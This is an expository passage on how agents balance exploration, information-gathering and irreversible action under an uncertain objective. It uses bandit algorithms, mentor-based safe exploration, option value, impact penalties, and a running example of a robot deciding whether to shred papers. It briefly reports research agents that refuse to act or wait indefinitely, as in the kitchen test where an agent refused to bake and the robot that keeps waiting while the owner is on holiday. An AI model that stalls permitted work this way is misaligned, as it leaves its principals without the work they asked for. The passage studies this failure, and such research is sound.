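*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, plays each arm with a probability equal to the probability that the arm is the best one, given the results so far. To do this, the agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payout rate. In each round it draws one rate for every arm from that arm's distribution, plays the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the result.

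The *upper confidence bound* rule plays the arm that could plausibly turn out best. Suppose payouts lie between 0 and 1, and an arm has averaged $\bar{x}$ over $N$ tries. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its bound as

$$\bar{x} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta$ is a small probability, chosen in advance, that limits how often the true rate may exceed the bound. The second term is large for arms the agent has rarely tried. If such an arm is as good as its bound suggests, playing it pays off. If not, playing it brings the bound down.

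The table below applies both rules to another three-armed example from Russo and colleagues. The last column uses $\delta = 0.05$.

| Arm | Tries | Average payout | Chance that Thompson sampling plays it | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Second | 1,000 | 0.4 | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Third | 5 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

The second and third arms have the same average, but only the third is worth exploring. Thompson sampling plays the third arm about one time in five. The upper confidence bound rule plays it every time until the arm's bound drops below 0.64, which takes a total of 27 tries if the average stays at 0.4.

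Neither rule, in this form, depends on how many rounds are left. In the two-arm example, Thompson sampling tries the unknown arm with probability 0.4 in each round until it has seen the payout. Over ten rounds this earns an expected 6.4, close to the best possible 6.7. But it does the same in the last round, when the information is useless, and this lowers its expected payout from 0.5 to 0.46. Russo and colleagues make a similar point about a gambler who is playing until his friends arrive. If he won't have time to try every arm, he does better to settle for a decent one.

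*Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that the expected number of times Thompson sampling plays an arm other than the best is at most twice that of any other rule, provided the arms are independent and change only when played. The factor of two cannot be reduced, even for two arms. The result confirms a conjecture from 2014, and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced the proof.

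The *Gittins index* instead rates each uncertain option by the sure payment that would be equally attractive. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain it with boxes from which the agent may keep only one prize. An open box holds 10. A second box costs 1 to open and is equally likely to hold 14 or nothing. A third also costs 1 to open and holds 18 with probability one fifth, and otherwise nothing. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose the second, which has an expected gain over the 10 of 1 after the opening cost, compared with 0.6 for the third.

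The index of a closed box is the sure prize $g$ at which opening the box would break even. For the second box, ½ × (14 − $g$) = 1, so $g$ is 12. For the third, ⅕ × (18 − $g$) = 1, so $g$ is 13. An agent that can open both should therefore start with the third box, which has the higher index, and open the second only if the third is empty. This plan is worth 11.4, compared with 11.3 for the opposite order.

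In the two-arm example, the unknown arm with $n$ rounds left is worth as much as a guaranteed reward of $0.4n/(0.4n + 0.6)$ per round. This value is 0.40 with one round left, 0.57 with two and 0.87 with ten, so the unknown arm beats the known arm's 0.5 only when at least two rounds remain. Scully and Terenin point out that the index gives the optimal policy only in a limited range of problems, although it often performs well in others.

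Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, calculate the value of information for each action. Learning an action's true value helps only if it changes what the agent does, either because an action that looked inferior turns out to be better than the current favourite or because the favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up. The gain is the difference in value between the two actions. The agent averages this gain over its credences, adds it to the action's expected value, and picks the action with the highest total.

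With ten rounds left in the two-arm example, there is a 0.4 chance that the unknown arm will earn an extra 0.5 in each of the nine later rounds, so the information is worth 1.8. Adding the expected payout of 0.4 for this round gives 2.2. The known arm scores 0.5, because the agent has nothing to learn from it. The difference of 1.7 is the same as the difference between 6.7 and 5. A single try rarely reveals an action's exact value, so Dearden and colleagues treat their figure as an upper limit on what the agent can learn from one try.

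### Choosing which question to ask

A program that learns to recognise junk mail usually starts from a set of messages that people have already labelled. In *active learning*, the program chooses which messages people label. *Machine Learning* (2025), a textbook, distinguishes this from searching for the best option. An active learner tries to approximate a whole function, such as which messages are junk, and does not need to find its highest point, so it has no reason to avoid examples that would be bad options.

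A common method is *uncertainty sampling*, in which the learner asks about the example it is least sure of. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the method to Lewis and Gale in 1994, and applies it to an agent that asks people for feedback on the situations and actions it finds most uncertain. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists several alternatives, including query by committee, in which the learner trains several models and asks about examples they disagree on. Another method estimates how much each label would reduce future errors. Developers of language models now use such methods to decide which of a model's responses people should judge, since good human feedback is expensive.

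The least certain example is not always the most useful one to ask about. Suppose the robot sorts the box of papers one sheet at a time and can show the owner a single sheet. Shredding a sheet is again worth +10 if it is unwanted and −40 if it is wanted, so shredding has positive expected value when the robot's credence $p$ that the sheet is unwanted is above 0.8. Below that point, a truthful answer is worth $10p$, because the robot would otherwise leave the sheet alone. Above it, the answer is worth $40(1 - p)$, because it may stop the robot from shredding a wanted sheet.

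| Credence that the sheet is unwanted | Value of a truthful answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 2 |

The robot should ask about a sheet with a probability of 0.8, where it is fairly sure what the owner wants but undecided about what to do. Uncertainty sampling would instead pick a sheet with a probability of 0.5.

### When the agent cannot see its reward

The bandit rules all require the agent to see the payout after each pull. In the general model that Russo and colleagues use, the agent observes an outcome and converts it into a reward with a function it already knows. An agent with an uncertain objective doesn't know that function, so it can see what happened but not how good it was. Its actions may teach it a great deal about the world and nothing about its goal, unless it gets evidence of the result's value from another source.

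Suppose the slot machine pays into an account that the agent can't inspect. The payouts still count, but trying the unknown arm once no longer helps the agent choose later. Over ten rounds, the unknown arm earns an expected 4 and the known arm earns 5, so the agent should never try the unknown arm.

Now suppose the agent can pay a fee for a report on the arm it has just played. If it tries the unknown arm, buys the report and then plays the better arm for the other nine rounds, it earns an expected 6.7 minus the fee. It can earn 5 without exploring, so this is worthwhile only if the fee is less than 1.7. If it could buy the report *before* playing, it would expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 minus the fee, and should be willing to pay up to 2. The difference arises because trying the unknown arm first loses an expected 0.3 and reveals nothing that the report doesn't.

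The robot's case is similar, but a trial can do serious damage. Suppose there are ten boxes of papers and the owner either wants all of them gone or wants all of them kept. A robot that could see its reward might shred one box as a test. With probability 0.7 it would find that shredding was right and go on to earn 100 in total, and with probability 0.3 it would lose 40 and stop. The expected total is 70 − 12 = 58, so the test looks worthwhile. Even with only two boxes, the expected total would be 14 − 12 = +2. But this robot can't see its reward, and the shreds look the same whichever the owner wants. Shredding one box as a test has an expected reward of −5 and leaves the robot's credence that the owner wants the papers gone at 0.7. If the robot phones the owner first, it can find out without risking a box, and its expected reward is 70 minus the penalty for calling.

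Thompson sampling never takes an action solely for information, because it only plays actions that might be best. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with a set of actions of which only one gives the full reward, plus a "revealing" action that identifies that one but never gives the full reward itself. Thompson sampling ignores the revealing action and tries the others one at a time. *Active Reinforcement Learning* finds the same fault in optimistic rules such as upper confidence bounds when an agent must give up some reward to see what an action earned. Taking an action and looking always earns less, by the amount given up, than taking the same action without looking, so a rule that chooses only among actions that might be best will never look. An agent that must give up reward for evidence about its goal needs some estimate of what the evidence is worth.

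### Paying to see rewards

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error from rewards. In *active* reinforcement learning, the agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to see the resulting reward. It earns the reward either way, but seeing it incurs a penalty. A clinical trial works like this if measuring each patient's outcome requires an expensive test.

The agent has no reason to pay a fee to observe the reward in a situation it cannot avoid, since that reward adds the same amount to the total of every plan. *Active Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of the opening position in chess, which occurs exactly once in every game. Observing such a reward may still be worth the fee if it is evidence about rewards elsewhere. One of the paper's experiments uses a long corridor that ends in a fork, where only the rewards at the two end points are worth the fee. Methods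 that estimated the value of information for each situation did better there than methods that paid equally often everywhere. In a second environment, a simple chain of situations, the methods that estimated this value paid too often and did worse overall.

The agent should also give up reward for information early, while more rounds remain in which to use it. In the two-arm example, trying the unknown arm and getting a report on it is worth 1.7 with ten rounds left and 0.7 with five, but has negative value with one. The best strategy is to gather information for a while and then stop for good. Knowing when to stop is hard because a single extra observation seldom changes which arm looks best, so an agent that values observations one at a time will tend to stop too soon.

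Hidden rewards also slow learning. Researchers measure a learner's performance by its *regret*, the total it loses by not choosing the best action from the start. In the worst case, regret over $n$ rounds grows in proportion to $n^{1/2}$ for an ordinary bandit and $n^{2/3}$ for one with paid observations, so a hundred times as many rounds means about 10 times the regret in the first case and 22 times in the second. Two nearly equal arms are hard to tell apart. An ordinary learner loses little while trying, because either arm is almost as good as the other, but a learner with paid observations loses the full fee each time it looks.

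In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) study a version in which the agent has records of past behaviour but can have only a limited number of situations scored. They find that the most useful scores are those that guide the agent along the best route and those that help it recover after a mistake. With well-chosen situations, the agent performs nearly as well as one that sees every score. Checking every possible selection is impractical, but repeatedly adding the situation that helps most comes close to the best selection in many of their tests. That method needs an evaluator who can judge the agent's overall performance during training. Without one, they use rules of thumb, whose success varies considerably between tasks.

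Agents cannot always choose to observe their rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) tests agents in several settings, including one where they can give up some reward to see the current one and another where they see rewards at random half the time. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) considers rewards that the agent may never be able to see. In its example, a supervisor leaves the room, so the agent no longer gets feedback even though the task hasn't changed. An optimistic agent does badly because it keeps trying the same action forever for a reward it cannot observe. The paper's method first makes the agent look for every reward it might be able to see, and after enough failed attempts assumes the worst about the rest.

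Suppose one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest that the agent will never see. The agent takes the gold, even if the third path leads to the chest. Likewise, a robot whose owner can never be reached would treat shredding as worth −40 and leave the papers alone. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that their method comes close to the best worst-case policy within a bounded number of steps. It also learned faster than an earlier method on more than 48 tests.

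### Seeking information for its own sake

Some researchers have designed agents that pursue information without first estimating what it is worth. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) builds on the *knowledge-seeking agent* of Orseau and colleagues, which always acts to learn as much as it can about which world it is in. The paper's agent, Inq, usually pursues reward but sometimes makes an exploratory "expedition" of one or more steps. The probability of an expedition rises with how much Inq expects to learn from it, up to a limit that is lower for longer expeditions. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, Inq explores less over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that its performance eventually approaches the best possible from its current situation, in any world whose behaviour a computer program could describe.

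How well the agent explores depends on how it measures information. A common shortcut rewards it for seeing things that are rare or hard to predict. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) tests this with a display of random digits and colours. The agent can collect such rewards by watching the display, although there is nothing to learn about it. Rewarding the agent for how much it learns about which world it is in works better. Such rewards always favour more exploration over less if the agent has finitely many candidate worlds, gives each some credence, and counts later information as much as earlier information.

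An agent of this kind learns about its goal only if the goal is part of what it is trying to find out. A robot that sought information about its physical surroundings might take the shredder apart and weigh every sheet of paper, but it would have no reason to ask the owner anything unless its candidate worlds also differed in what the owner wants.

### Exploring when mistakes are permanent

A bandit player who picks a bad arm can switch in the next round. Most results about exploration similarly assume that the agent can make up for any mistake or periodically starts afresh. Researchers know a lot about how quickly agents can learn under such assumptions. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, report that theorists have recently settled how much data an agent needs in several major models with finitely many situations and actions. They also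 note that an agent with a simulator doesn't need to explore, because it can test any action in any situation there. A household robot can practise shredding in a simulator, but it can't learn there what its owner wants.

If some mistakes are permanent, thorough exploration becomes dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents, such as Inq, that eventually perform as well as possible in every world a computer program could describe. However often such an agent has tried something without success, there is a describable world in which trying it once more brings the highest reward forever. An agent that stopped trying would fail in that world, so it has to keep trying everything.

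Suppose some course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, and the agent keeps getting opportunities to take it. The agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 1,000. In the long run, it is certain to be either destroyed or "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for losing the ability to do anything that might destroy it. They assume only that the real world offers no way to get almost the highest possible reward forever. The guarantee of eventual good performance doesn't protect the agent, because the standard is the best the agent could do from its current position, and an agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet that standard.

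Agents that maximise expected reward can avoid this fate by deciding to stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing at first but may start to give 1 at some unknown time. At the outset, the second action is worth trying, because doing so has an average value of 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, its credence that the action will never give a reward rises to about 99%. Another try would then be worth at most about 0.46, so the agent gives up on the action, and will never find out if that was a mistake. Cohen and colleagues regard this as reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

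Caution is not enough if the agent has no idea which actions are dangerous. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two untried actions. One leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. Trial and error cannot guarantee a good result, so the agent needs outside help.

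Cohen and colleagues (2020) propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but the agent's safety depends on the mentor avoiding disasters. Some researchers would instead have a person veto the agent's dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer that approach where the person can reliably recognise danger, but doubt that people can do so in complex environments. People may avoid some dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not see the danger if an agent starts on it.

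Whenever Plaut and colleagues' agent meets a situation unlike those it has asked about before, it asks what the mentor would do. They prove that, under certain assumptions, both its average loss compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help shrink towards zero. The proof allows for permanent mistakes and for a world in which the agent never meets exactly the same situation twice, but it requires that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

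The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, the agent needs about four million times as many steps to halve the bound on average loss.

Plaut and colleagues' result also applies to an agent that can't see its reward. Their agent observes only its situation, its own actions and the mentor's answers, so everything it learns about what to do comes from the mentor. The guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so if the robot's owner is careless with important papers, an equally careless robot satisfies it.

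## What makes an action provisional

An agent that must avoid permanent mistakes can sometimes start a job in a form it can still undo and see whether anything goes wrong, instead of stopping to ask for help. A school does this when it publishes a provisional timetable in June, invites teachers to report clashes, and corrects the timetable before term starts.

An action is *provisional* if the agent takes it before settling the question it depends on, can undo or revise it without too much effort or harm, and watches for evidence that it should do so. For example, a school might issue a timetable in June and revise it after teachers report problems. The June version would in effect be final, however bad it was, if the school had no time to reprint it or if nobody read the teachers' reports.

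Some actions are easier to undo than others. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that some effects fade once the agent stops producing them, while others last until somebody works to reverse them. How much effort or expense is tolerable also depends on the stakes. For example, reprinting a timetable is worth it to avoid a year of clashes, but not to fix a spelling mistake.

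### Questions, experiments, hedges and delays

Suppose the robot carries the papers to the shredder, stacks them where the owner will see them, and waits. It carries them back if the owner objects and shreds them if nobody does. Stacking the papers is a provisional action because it gets part of the job done and the robot can reverse it.

Phoning the owner gets none of the job done. *Thinking by Doing and Doing by Thinking* (Neth and Müller, 2008) classifies actions by what would make them succeed. A "theoretical" action succeeds by changing the agent's own state of mind, and a "practical" one by changing its surroundings. Finding out what the owner wants is theoretical, even if the robot has to dial a number to do it, and moving the papers is practical. Neth and Müller add that an action can be classified only relative to a goal. Whether an action is provisional also depends on the goal.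 Stacking the papers is provisional if the goal is to dispose of them, but it finishes the job if the goal is to clear the hall.

The robot could also run the shredder empty to see whether the owner comes when they hear it. This would only be an experiment, since it would not deal with any of the papers. Or the robot could shred half of them. If the rewards are proportional to the amount of paper, this halves the worst loss to 20 and has an expected reward of −2.5. Shredding half is a hedge because it limits the damage, but the robot learns nothing from it and can't restore the shredded papers.

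Mere delay is harder to distinguish from provisional action, because the robot waits in both cases. But an owner's silence about a stack of papers beside a shredder is evidence, whereas their silence about a box in its usual place is not, because the box gives them nothing to object to. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) contains a related result about a decision maker who must travel to one of two rewards and is unsure what one of them is worth. If observations are better from some positions than others, the best choice can be to approach the uncertain reward purely to get a better look, even when it currently seems somewhat worse.

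### What stacking is worth

Suppose stacking the papers and waiting reduces the payoff by 0.5 because of the effort and lost time. An owner who wants to keep the papers will notice and object nine times in ten, and an owner who wants them gone will never object.

| What the owner wants and does | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants them gone, says nothing | 0.70 | +10 | 7.0 |
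| Wants them kept, objects | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants them kept, says nothing | 0.03 | −40 | −1.2 |

The plan is worth 7 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 5.3. A phone call that always produced a truthful answer would be worth 7 minus the cost of making it, so stacking is better once the call costs more than 1.7. The provisional action gives worse evidence than the call, but for an owner who hates interruptions it may still be the better choice. (Systems that act and then wait for correction come up again in "How machines choose between asking, probing and acting".)

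The plan depends heavily on somebody seeing the stack. If the robot waits and nobody objects, its credence that the owner wants the papers gone rises from 0.7 to 0.7/0.73, or about 0.96, but only because an owner who wanted them kept would probably have spoken up. If an owner who wanted them kept objected less than about 46% of the time, the plan would be worth less than leaving the box in the hall. If that owner is away half the time and the robot doesn't know when, the objection rate falls to 45% and the plan is worth −0.1.

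### Marriages, pilots and drafts

Some actions meet only part of the definition, or meet it only for a while. In a trial marriage, a couple live as if married before deciding whether to stay together. They can separate, but a shared mortgage or a child makes separating harder, so the trial can stop being provisional without either partner deciding that it should. The trial also fails to meet the definition if neither partner ever asks how it is going. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) uses marriage as an example. Where law or custom makes divorce difficult, people have reason to do far more to keep their options open before the wedding.

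A pilot policy can make itself hard to reverse. Suppose a city offers free buses for a year, and thousands of residents sell their cars. The council can still bring fares back, but residents who now depend on the buses will fight it. The evidence has changed too. A survey at the end of the year will find more support for free buses, partly because the pilot gave people a reason to want them. The pilot was provisional when it began, and by the end it is much less so. ("When the agent can steer what it learns about its goal" returns to this problem.)

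Sending out a draft for comment is provisional if the author will read the comments and can still change the text. If the book is already at the printer, asking for comments is only a courtesy. Even when the text can still change, the author can't take back a secret that readers have already seen in it.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists developed much of the theory of reversible and irreversible choices while thinking about land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. People will learn more over time about how much the forest is worth to later generations, but logging it now removes the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher argued, as Sunstein recounts, that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be reduced to reflect "the loss of options it entails".

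*Option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. (Environmental economists often call this "quasi-option value" because they had already used "option value" for a different quantity, which depends on dislike of risk.) Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, illustrate the possible stakes with a wild relative of corn that grows back every year without replanting. It was found in a remote part of Mexico that was due for development. They estimate that successfully crossing it with ordinary corn could save American farmers about $4 billion a year.

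Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning with two periods. Development in the first period locks in development in the second. If the land is still untouched when the second period starts, the owner learns the true benefits and then chooses. Write $B(0,\theta)$ for the second-period benefit of preserving the land and $B(1,\theta)$ for the benefit of developing it, where $\theta$ stands for whatever is unknown at the start. Option value is then

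$$E\big[\max\{B(0,\theta),\,B(1,\theta)\}\big] \;-\; \max\big\{E[B(0,\theta)],\,E[B(1,\theta)]\big\}.$$

This is the value of learning $\theta$ before choosing, so by Good's theorem it is never negative. The owner can gain it only by leaving the land undeveloped in the first period.

The same reasoning applies to the robot's box. Suppose the box stands beside the recycling bin, so that the robot's credence that the owner wants the papers gone is 0.875 and shredding them now has an expected value of +3.75. If the owner will be home tomorrow and will say what they want, waiting has an expected value of 0.875 × 10 = 8.75. The option value is 8.75 − 3.75 = 5, so the robot should wait unless a day's delay would lose more than that, whereas a robot that considered only the expected value of shredding now would shred at once.

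Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, found this kind of mistake in planning for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this "irreversibility effect" holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for decision makers who are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

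A numerical example in the OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows how being able to wait makes irreversible action harder to justify. A forest preserved in both periods is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it now and clearing it later is worth 140. If the two possibilities are equally likely, committing to preserve it forever is worth 190. Waiting is worth 230, because the owner will preserve the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one. Clearing the forest today is therefore justified only if it is worth more than 230. Without the option to wait, the threshold would be 190.

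Measurements of option value are scarce, and their results differ. The OECD describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. Respondents implicitly required compensation for committing now instead of waiting a year and learning more, and it came to over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. In a study of Costa Rican forests, however, option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

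Fisher also explains why two of the marks of provisional action depend on each other. The option to postpone a decision has value only if the decision maker will learn something by waiting, and what they learn has value only if they can still act on it. A robot that stacks the papers instead of shredding them gains nothing by waiting if it ignores the owner, and anything it learns from the owner after shredding them comes too late to save them.

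### Balancing reward, learning and options

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe three concerns that an agent with an uncertain objective must balance: earning reward now, learning about the true reward function, and preserving its ability to pursue that function once it knows more. The agent can't leave all acting until it has finished learning. As they put it, nobody would be happy with a household robot that had to learn how they want their walls painted before it would bake a cake.

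A method that handled all three together would maximise expected reward while accounting for everything the agent might learn. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found existing methods of this kind too slow, and suited only to settings where keeping options open didn't matter. They therefore used a separate penalty to keep options open, adapted from work by Turner and colleagues.

Let $Q_r(s,a)$ be the total reward that the agent could expect, according to reward function $r$, if it took action $a$ in situation $s$ and then did as well as possible by $r$. Let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

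$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = E_r\big[\max(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\,0)\big].$$

For each candidate reward function, the agent works out how much less it could achieve after the action than after doing nothing. It counts losses but not gains, and averages them over its credences. It then picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{Impact}(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

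For the box beside the recycling bin, shredding loses no reward if the owner wants the papers gone. If the owner wants them kept, shredding lowers the best achievable reward from 0 to −40. The penalty is therefore 0.125 × 40 = 5. Carrying the papers to the shredder has no penalty, apart from any small loss of reward from carrying them back.

Turner and colleagues subtract their penalty from the reward itself, so it counts against every plan that includes the penalised step. With λ at 1, a plan to carry the papers to the shredder and shred them would score 3.75 − 5 = −1.25, and the robot would never pick up the box. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply the penalty only when the agent chooses its next action. The robot can then carry the papers to the shredder as part of a plan to shred them, but stop there because the penalty applies only to the shredding. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want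 an agent to start on plans with large effects but to pause and get more information about the reward before taking an action that would destroy options.

One experiment tested this in a simulated kitchen, where flour can become dough or pasta, and dough can become cake or avocado toast. No step is reversible. If one source of evidence favours cake and the other favours toast, the agent should make dough, which serves both goals, and then stop. It often did, but with some methods of combining the evidence, it occasionally made nothing.

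### Who decides what counts as reversible

An obvious objection is that whether an action can be undone seems to depend on the owner's values, so the agent can't tell what it can undo while it is uncertain about them. The robot can undo the stacking by carrying the papers back to the hall if the owner only cares where they are, but not if it shuffled papers the owner had spent a weekend putting in order.

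Sunstein points out that every act is irreversible under a narrow enough description, because time runs in one direction. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Some permanent losses, such as losing a wisdom tooth, hardly matter. Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible", and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a judgement of value.

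The penalty of Krasheninnikov and colleagues partly answers the objection. It requires the agent only to keep the candidate reward functions achievable, not to restore the world exactly, so values enter through the choice of candidates. How well this works depends on the list. In one version of the kitchen test, both sources strongly reward either cake or toast and mildly reward pasta. If the list includes a reward function on which only pasta matters, the agent should save the flour. If it includes only functions that lead to cake or toast, the agent should make dough. Similarly, a robot will count shuffling the papers as harmless if their order doesn't matter under any of its candidate reward functions.

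Even a good list may not fully capture the kind of loss involved. Sunstein argues that people who call the extinction of a species irreversible often mean not only that it closes off options, but also that the species was unique and nothing else is valuable in quite the same way. The robot could save every word of a dead grandmother's letters by scanning them before shredding them, but the owner might not accept that the scans preserved anything of value.

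### An agent that never finishes

The opposite worry is that an agent focused on keeping its options open will never do anything final. Most useful work eliminates some options. For example, a baked cake can't be turned back into flour, and a shredding robot has to destroy documents to do its job.

One reply is that waiting can cause irreversible losses too. In Sunstein's example of climate policy, a country that waits may suffer permanent warming, while one that acts may spend money it can't recover. To judge which course is more cautious, the decision maker has to compare the likelihood and size of these losses. Delay can also mean missing an opportunity. According to *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, waiting can be better than acting now only if the agent will be better informed later, or if the action itself will become more beneficial.

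An agent that estimates option value properly will therefore stop waiting at some point. In *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, delay is often best when the two rewards are hard to tell apart and waiting loses little, which suggests stopping when either condition no longer holds. An agent with a fixed penalty may not stop. Suppose the owner has said nothing about the stack, so the robot's credence is 0.96, and waiting another day lowers the payoff by 0.5. Shredding is worth about 7.9, but with λ at 1 the penalty lowers its score to 6.3. Waiting scores 7.4, so the robot waits. If a second day of silence is as informative as the first, the penalty falls to about 0.2 and the robot shreds. But if the owner has gone on holiday, the silence is no longer evidence, so the penalty stays the same and the robot will wait every day until the owner returns.

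In this example, the weight λ acts as the probability that waiting one more day will reveal what the owner wants. The penalty of 1.6 equals what the robot would gain from learning this, so waiting is worthwhile only if the probability is above about 0.3. The weight should be 1 if the owner is certain to answer tomorrow and 0 if they never will. During the holiday, the robot mistakenly keeps the same weight even though it no longer has any chance of learning anything.

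Considering too wide a range of candidate objectives can also paralyse an agent. In another kitchen test, both sources of evidence favoured making a cake. One method for combining them still assigned substantial probability to reward functions that punish cakes, and its agent refused to bake. If an agent gives enough weight to every imaginable objective, almost any action will look like a serious loss under at least one of them.

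### Holding a goal open to revision

So far the robot has been unsure whether the owner wants the papers gone or kept, but it has not treated this list of two options as provisional. The owner might see the stack and ask the robot to shred the bills and frame the letters, which is neither option. *Provisionality*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2023), gives a broader account that covers such cases. It applies the word "provisional" to any element of a mind, such as a belief, a concept or a decision, that the mind ought to treat as open to revision.

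The "ought" is important because a mind may treat something as settled when it shouldn't, or keep questioning something it could safely rely on. An element can also be provisional without ever changing. For example, the robot was right to treat its plan to shred the papers as provisional even if the owner never objects.

Treating an element this way means not relying on it to stay the same or to do only one job. The mind should expect it to break down in unfamiliar settings, look for ways to improve it, and check whether each new idea requires changing it. Some of this is ordinary updating, which shifts credence among possibilities the mind is already considering. But the mind may also lack the right possibility. tsvibt's example is the concept of a function, which mathematicians repeatedly expanded while keeping much of its original character. They could not have reached the new definitions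 by shifting credence among the old ones.

A reader objected that on this account almost everything is provisional, and that nobody can live that way because constant checking takes too much effort. The reader suggested keeping one general reservation instead: "unless I'm wrong about everything". That takes little effort, but it doesn't help an agent decide which assumptions to check. The robot, for example, has more reason to doubt that its two candidates cover what the owner might want than to doubt that shredding is permanent.

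Goals may be an exception. tsvibt suggests that a mind that keeps its preferences fixed can suitably treat them as fixed, although he adds that they may come under pressure to be provisional. The robot can keep a fixed aim of doing what the owner wants while treating its guesses about what that is as provisional. A student who is unsure what to want from a career may have no such fixed aim, and may have to act for an end that she is only considering.

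## What an agent may rationally act on before the evidence is settled

An agent that acts provisionally can't rely on the answer to the question its action depends on, because it doesn't have that answer yet. It is therefore unclear what makes the action rational. Philosophers have discussed this problem mainly for unsettled beliefs, such as those of a doctor who has not yet diagnosed her patient. ("Acting for a goal one has not yet settled on" takes up unsettled desires.)

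Suppose a patient has a high fever. The doctor has a credence of 0.6 that the cause is a bacterial infection, which an antibiotic would cure, and 0.4 that it is an inflammatory disease, which the antibiotic would not help. She starts the antibiotic now, partly to treat the patient and partly to see how the fever responds. With the drug, the fever falls within two days in 80% of patients who have the infection and 20% of those who have the inflammatory disease. If this patient's fever falls in that time, the doctor's credence in an infection will rise to 0.86. If it doesn't, her credence will drop to 0.27 and she will change the treatment.

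This looks like good medicine, but three plausible premises seem to imply that the doctor has no rational basis for it:

1. Rational action rests on attitudes that the agent has settled on.
2. While an agent is inquiring into a question, she has not settled it.
3. Agents take information-gathering actions while they are inquiring.

Blood tests and phone calls are ways of gathering information, and they can hardly lack a rational basis. So an argument that information-gathering actions lack one has either a false premise or a conclusion that doesn't follow.

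### Why the premises are plausible

Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, defend a strict version of the premise that rational action rests on settled attitudes, on which people should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. In one of their examples, someone holding one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a $5,000 first prize reasons that her ticket will lose, so she should accept an offer of one cent for it. The ticket almost certainly will lose, but the reasoning is absurd, and they think the best explanation is that she doesn't *know* it will lose. In another example, a doctor rightly performs a risky operation that is worth the risk, but she does so for a bad reason, namely that the patient will not die.

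They add that knowing a claim is enough to act on it when the best option depends on whether the claim is true. Whether to give the antibiotic depends on whether the patient has an infection. The doctor doesn't know that the patient has one, so she must not reason "it's an infection, so I should give the antibiotic".

In *Inquiry and Belief*, Friedman (2019) supports the premise that inquirers have not settled their question. She imagines the fictional detective Inspector Morse investigating a murder he committed. He visits the scene and questions witnesses to avoid suspicion, but he isn't really inquiring into who did it. A real inquirer also has what Friedman calls an *interrogative attitude* towards the question, such as curiosity or wondering. Morse still wouldn't be inquiring if he falsely believed he was the killer. Friedman concludes that nobody ought to inquire into a question while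 believing a complete answer to it.

This norm permits double-checking, but it implies that a fully rational double-checker drops the belief before reopening the question. Friedman uses it to explain why a surgeon who ought to recheck the details of an operation shouldn't yet believe she has them right. By the same reasoning, the doctor with the feverish patient ought to keep inquiring, so she shouldn't believe the cause is an infection.

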